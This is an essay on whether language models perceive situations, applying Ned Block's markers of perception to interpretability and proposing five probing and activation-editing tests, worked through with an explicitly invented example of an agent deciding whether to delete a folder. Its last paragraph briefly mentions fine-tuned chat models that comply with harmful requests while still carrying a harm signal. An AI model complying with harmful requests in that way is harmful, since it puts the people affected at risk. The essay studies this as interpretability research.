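Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, accepts that people perceive some rich properties, such as being a face, but doubts that they perceive evaluative ones. In one disputed result, called "moral pop-out", people recognized words about morality slightly more often than other words when both were hard to read. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl then found an effect of about the same size with words about fashion. The moral words were related in meaning, so each may have made the next easier to recognize. A shared vocabulary can mislead someone testing a probe for harm in much the same way.

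An experiment by Keith Payne, which Block also discusses, shows how to separate the two processes. People briefly saw a Black or a White face and then a gun or a tool, and had to identify the object. Under time pressure, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face. When they could correct their answers with no time limit, the stereotyped errors disappeared. A visual illusion would have persisted, so the bias probably lay in judgment, although Block does not consider the evidence strong.

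#### Which markers carry over

The review *Seeing fast and thinking slow* calls it an open question whether Block's markers of perception extend to artificial systems. Most of the markers do not extend to transformers.

Automaticity is the mark of perception that carries over best to language models. Byrne describes early vision as mandatory, since people see an illusion whether they want to or not. Some processing is trivially automatic in a transformer, because every layer runs on every token. The test is therefore whether the activations represent fragility even when the task does not require it.

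Speed cannot show whether a language model's concept is perceptual, because every token passes through the same number of layers. Persistence under reflection, the marker in Payne's experiment, cannot show this either. Later reasoning cannot change the activations a model has already computed over a note, so they persist whether or not the concept is perceptual.

Perception's independence from belief applies only partly to language models. Two equal lines can look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, a signal for fragility should not depend on whether the prompt includes instructions to be careful. But if the context shows that a second backup exists, the signal should fall at later mentions of the folder. If it stayed high, it would be responding to alarming words.

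Block relies most on adaptation as a marker of perception. After long exposure to one stimulus, people see the next one as shifted away from it, and the effect often depends on both stimuli reaching the same part of the retina. A model has no retina, and a shift in its scores could come from ordinary comparison. In one study Block describes, people who had watched two strong job interviews rated an average candidate lower, which he argues was not perceptual adaptation. A model that rates a folder as less fragile after reading about two files that have no other copy might be making the same kind of comparison.

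### Five tests

The definitions of representation and the marker of automaticity suggest five criteria for distinguishing a perceptual concept from an output check. The first three can be tested with a probe alone, but the last two require editing the activations. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that probing and steering together make a stronger test than either alone.

| Criterion | Experiment | Result against the perceptual reading |
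|---|---|---|
| The concept appears when nobody asks for a judgment | Ask the model to translate the note about the folder | The probe does no better than a text-only classifier |
| It varies with the situation while the response stays fixed | Compare caches with sole copies among runs that ended in the same action | The scores no longer separate them |
| It survives changes in the response policy | Instruct the model always or never to ask for confirmation, or fine-tune it to ask less | Separation rises and falls with the rate of asking |
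| It serves several later uses | Edit the concept, then have the model delete, back up or choose between folders | Only the choice to go ahead or ask changes |
| Changing it alters the model's account of the situation | Edit the concept, then ask how long the folder would take to restore | The model asks for confirmation more often but gives the same account |

In the translation and policy tests, the researcher has to put the instruction before the note. If the instruction comes after, the activations over the note are identical in every condition, so the tests are impossible to fail. Putting the note first is useful for a different purpose, because a signal that appears before the model has read any request cannot be a decision about that request, though it might be a general readiness to be careful.

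An output check that ran on every prompt could pass the translation test, because it would respond to a sole copy even with no deletion pending. Holding the response fixed doesn't rule out such a check, since its warning might be too weak to change the action. The policy test is harder for such a check to pass, but a model could keep computing the warning even if it no longer affected the model's actions under the new policy.

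Edits to a model's representations can help distinguish a perceptual concept from an output check if the later tasks call for different responses to the same fact. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, if a model uses its belief that umbrellas keep people dry, editing the model to represent that belief as false should lead it to recommend a newspaper to someone going out in the rain. For fragility, the best tasks are those where the model should act because something is the only copy, such as by giving it the last free backup slot.

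When asking for the model's account, the researcher should again offer neutral answers, such as "A" for minutes and "B" for days. The researcher should also ask about unrelated facts, such as who owns the folder. If the answers to these unrelated questions change too, the edit has affected more than the concept of fragility.

### A worked verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains a linear probe for fragility at a middle layer of an agent model. Each prompt contains a request followed by a note about data_07, and the probe reads the activation at the note's last token. Every training prompt asks the model to delete data_07, and the model did so every time. The note describes data_07 as a cache in half of the prompts and as the only copy in the other half.

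The researcher replaces the deletion request with a request to translate the note into French. On new notes, the probe's AUROC is 0.90, compared with 0.66 for the best text-only classifier, so the signal evidently doesn't depend on a pending deletion.

**Fixed response.** In the crossed design, the average scores are:

| Note about data_07 | User asked to delete data_07 | User asked to delete data_08 |
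|---|---|---|
| Cache | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Only copy | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The fragility effect is ½[(2.1 − 0.3) + (2.4 − 0.4)] = 1.9, and the authorization effect is ½[(2.1 − 2.4) + (0.3 − 0.4)] = −0.2. Among new runs in which the model deleted data_07, the AUROC is still 0.88, so the probe is not just detecting the action the model is about to take.

The model asks before deleting 97 percent of the sole copies when its opening instruction is always to ask, and 4 percent when the instruction is never to ask. The probe's separation, d′, hardly changes between the two instructions (2.0 and 1.9). In a version fine-tuned to ask less often, d′ is 1.1 with the original probe and 1.8 with a refitted one, so the model has kept most of the information.

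For notes about caches, the researcher sets the model's activations along the probe's direction to the average for sole copies. As a control, the researcher makes edits of the same size along 20 random directions.

| What the model does | No edit | Fragility edit | Random edits, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before deleting data_07 | 8% | 57% | 10% |
| Gives data_07 the last backup slot | 21% | 54% | 23% |
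| Deletes data_07 in a drill that calls for the hardest folder to restore | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| Answers that data_07 would take days to restore | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Answers that data_07 belongs to the finance team | 31% | 32% | 31% |

The recovery drill is especially informative because the edit makes the model more likely to delete the folder, whereas a check against deletion would make it less likely to. But the model's account of the restoration time barely changes, which counts against the perceptual reading.

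That failure might come from the edit. According to the note, a script can recreate the cache in minutes, and the model can copy this answer from tokens the researcher didn't edit. So the researcher repeats the edit over every token of the note. After this edit, 44 percent of the answers are "days", compared with 8 percent after random edits, and the answers about ownership don't change.

The perceptual reading now fits better than an output check, at least for this model and these folders, but only for how hard a folder is to restore, not how easy it is to break. If the share of "days" had stayed at 9 percent, it would have been better to describe the concept as a signal that data_07 is important. Such a signal could affect all three choices in the table without representing the folder as hard to restore.

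### Objections to the perceptual reading

An early signal may reflect only the words of the prompt. In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) holds that the first states in a perceptual system, such as human vision, register information about the surroundings but cannot be accurate or inaccurate, and so are not yet perceptions. By the same reasoning, if the phrase "only copy" triggers a signal in the second layer, that signal registers the phrase but cannot be wrong about the folder, which it does not yet represent.

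Burge's wider account suggests a reply to the objection. Phillips and Block, in *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, explain that he links the objectivity of perception to constancies, such as a shirt looking white in both sun and shade. The counterpart in text is a score that stays the same when different words convey the same fact. For example, it should be the same whether the text says "this is the only copy" or the model has to infer that from a failed backup drive. The score should also change when the same words describe a different fact, as in "this is no longer the only copy". A signal that passes both tests will probably appear some way above the first layers, so the objection limits how early a perceptual signal can appear but still allows one before the decision.

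The concept may also come from the probe rather than the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a flexible enough probe can score highly by exploiting noise. Even a simple probe learns the category defined by its labels, which may not be one the model uses. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers might read an activation, and does not expect any single probe to match exactly how the model reads it.

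Edits only partly answer the question, because their effects depend on the model's later layers. They can also show that the probe is mislabeled. If the edit raises the model's estimate of what data_07 is worth but not its estimate of the restoration time, the direction represents something closer to "valuable" than to "fragile". Value might still be a perceptual concept, but the researcher would have to test this with new examples, such as a valuable database that has a working backup.

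Perception may also be the wrong category for a network without senses. Block argues that perception is by nature iconic (roughly, picture-like) and does not involve concepts or propositions. A language model's input is already symbolic. A model that infers from an error message that thesis_data has no backup is more like a person who forms a belief from reading a report than one who sees a crack in a glass.

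Some perception-like structure can still arise from text alone. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) compared how models arrange colors, pitches, tastes and emotions in their activations with how humans arrange them. The structure was weak in early layers, became organized in the middle layers and faded in later ones. This is evidence that models can learn about perceptual properties, but it doesn't establish that they perceive them. The objection is therefore right about the word "perceptual", and "representation of the situation" would be less misleading. The five tests would stay the same, because they concern what a state does between the input and the response.

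The hardest objection to answer is that recognition and checking may be one graded process with no boundary between them. Each layer might turn a little more of the evidence about a folder into a tendency to ask for confirmation. Some states also seem to serve both functions. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* distinguishes representations of how the world is from representations of how a system would like it to be. A state meaning "handle with care" both describes the folder and indicates how to treat it, much as Anthropic's feature for risky code seemed to combine a description with a negative judgment.

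Researchers could measure such a gradient by making the same edit at each layer, scaled to the size of the activations there, and comparing its effect on the model's account of the folder with its effect on the choice to ask. Both effects should shrink at higher layers, as the effects of patching do. If the effect on the account disappeared within a few layers while the effect on the choice remained, the process would have fairly distinct stages. If the balance between the two effects shifted slowly, the process would be better described as a gradient, and the perceptual reading would be more accurate for lower layers than for higher ones.

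Two processes can also work closely together and still be separable. Block quotes the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who reports that the intensity of touch and temperature and their pleasantness involve different brain areas. A warm object can stop being pleasant as the body heats up, but the person can still recognize it. Fine-tuned chat models that comply with harmful requests are partly similar, because their activations still contain a harm signal, although nobody has shown that the models still use it.
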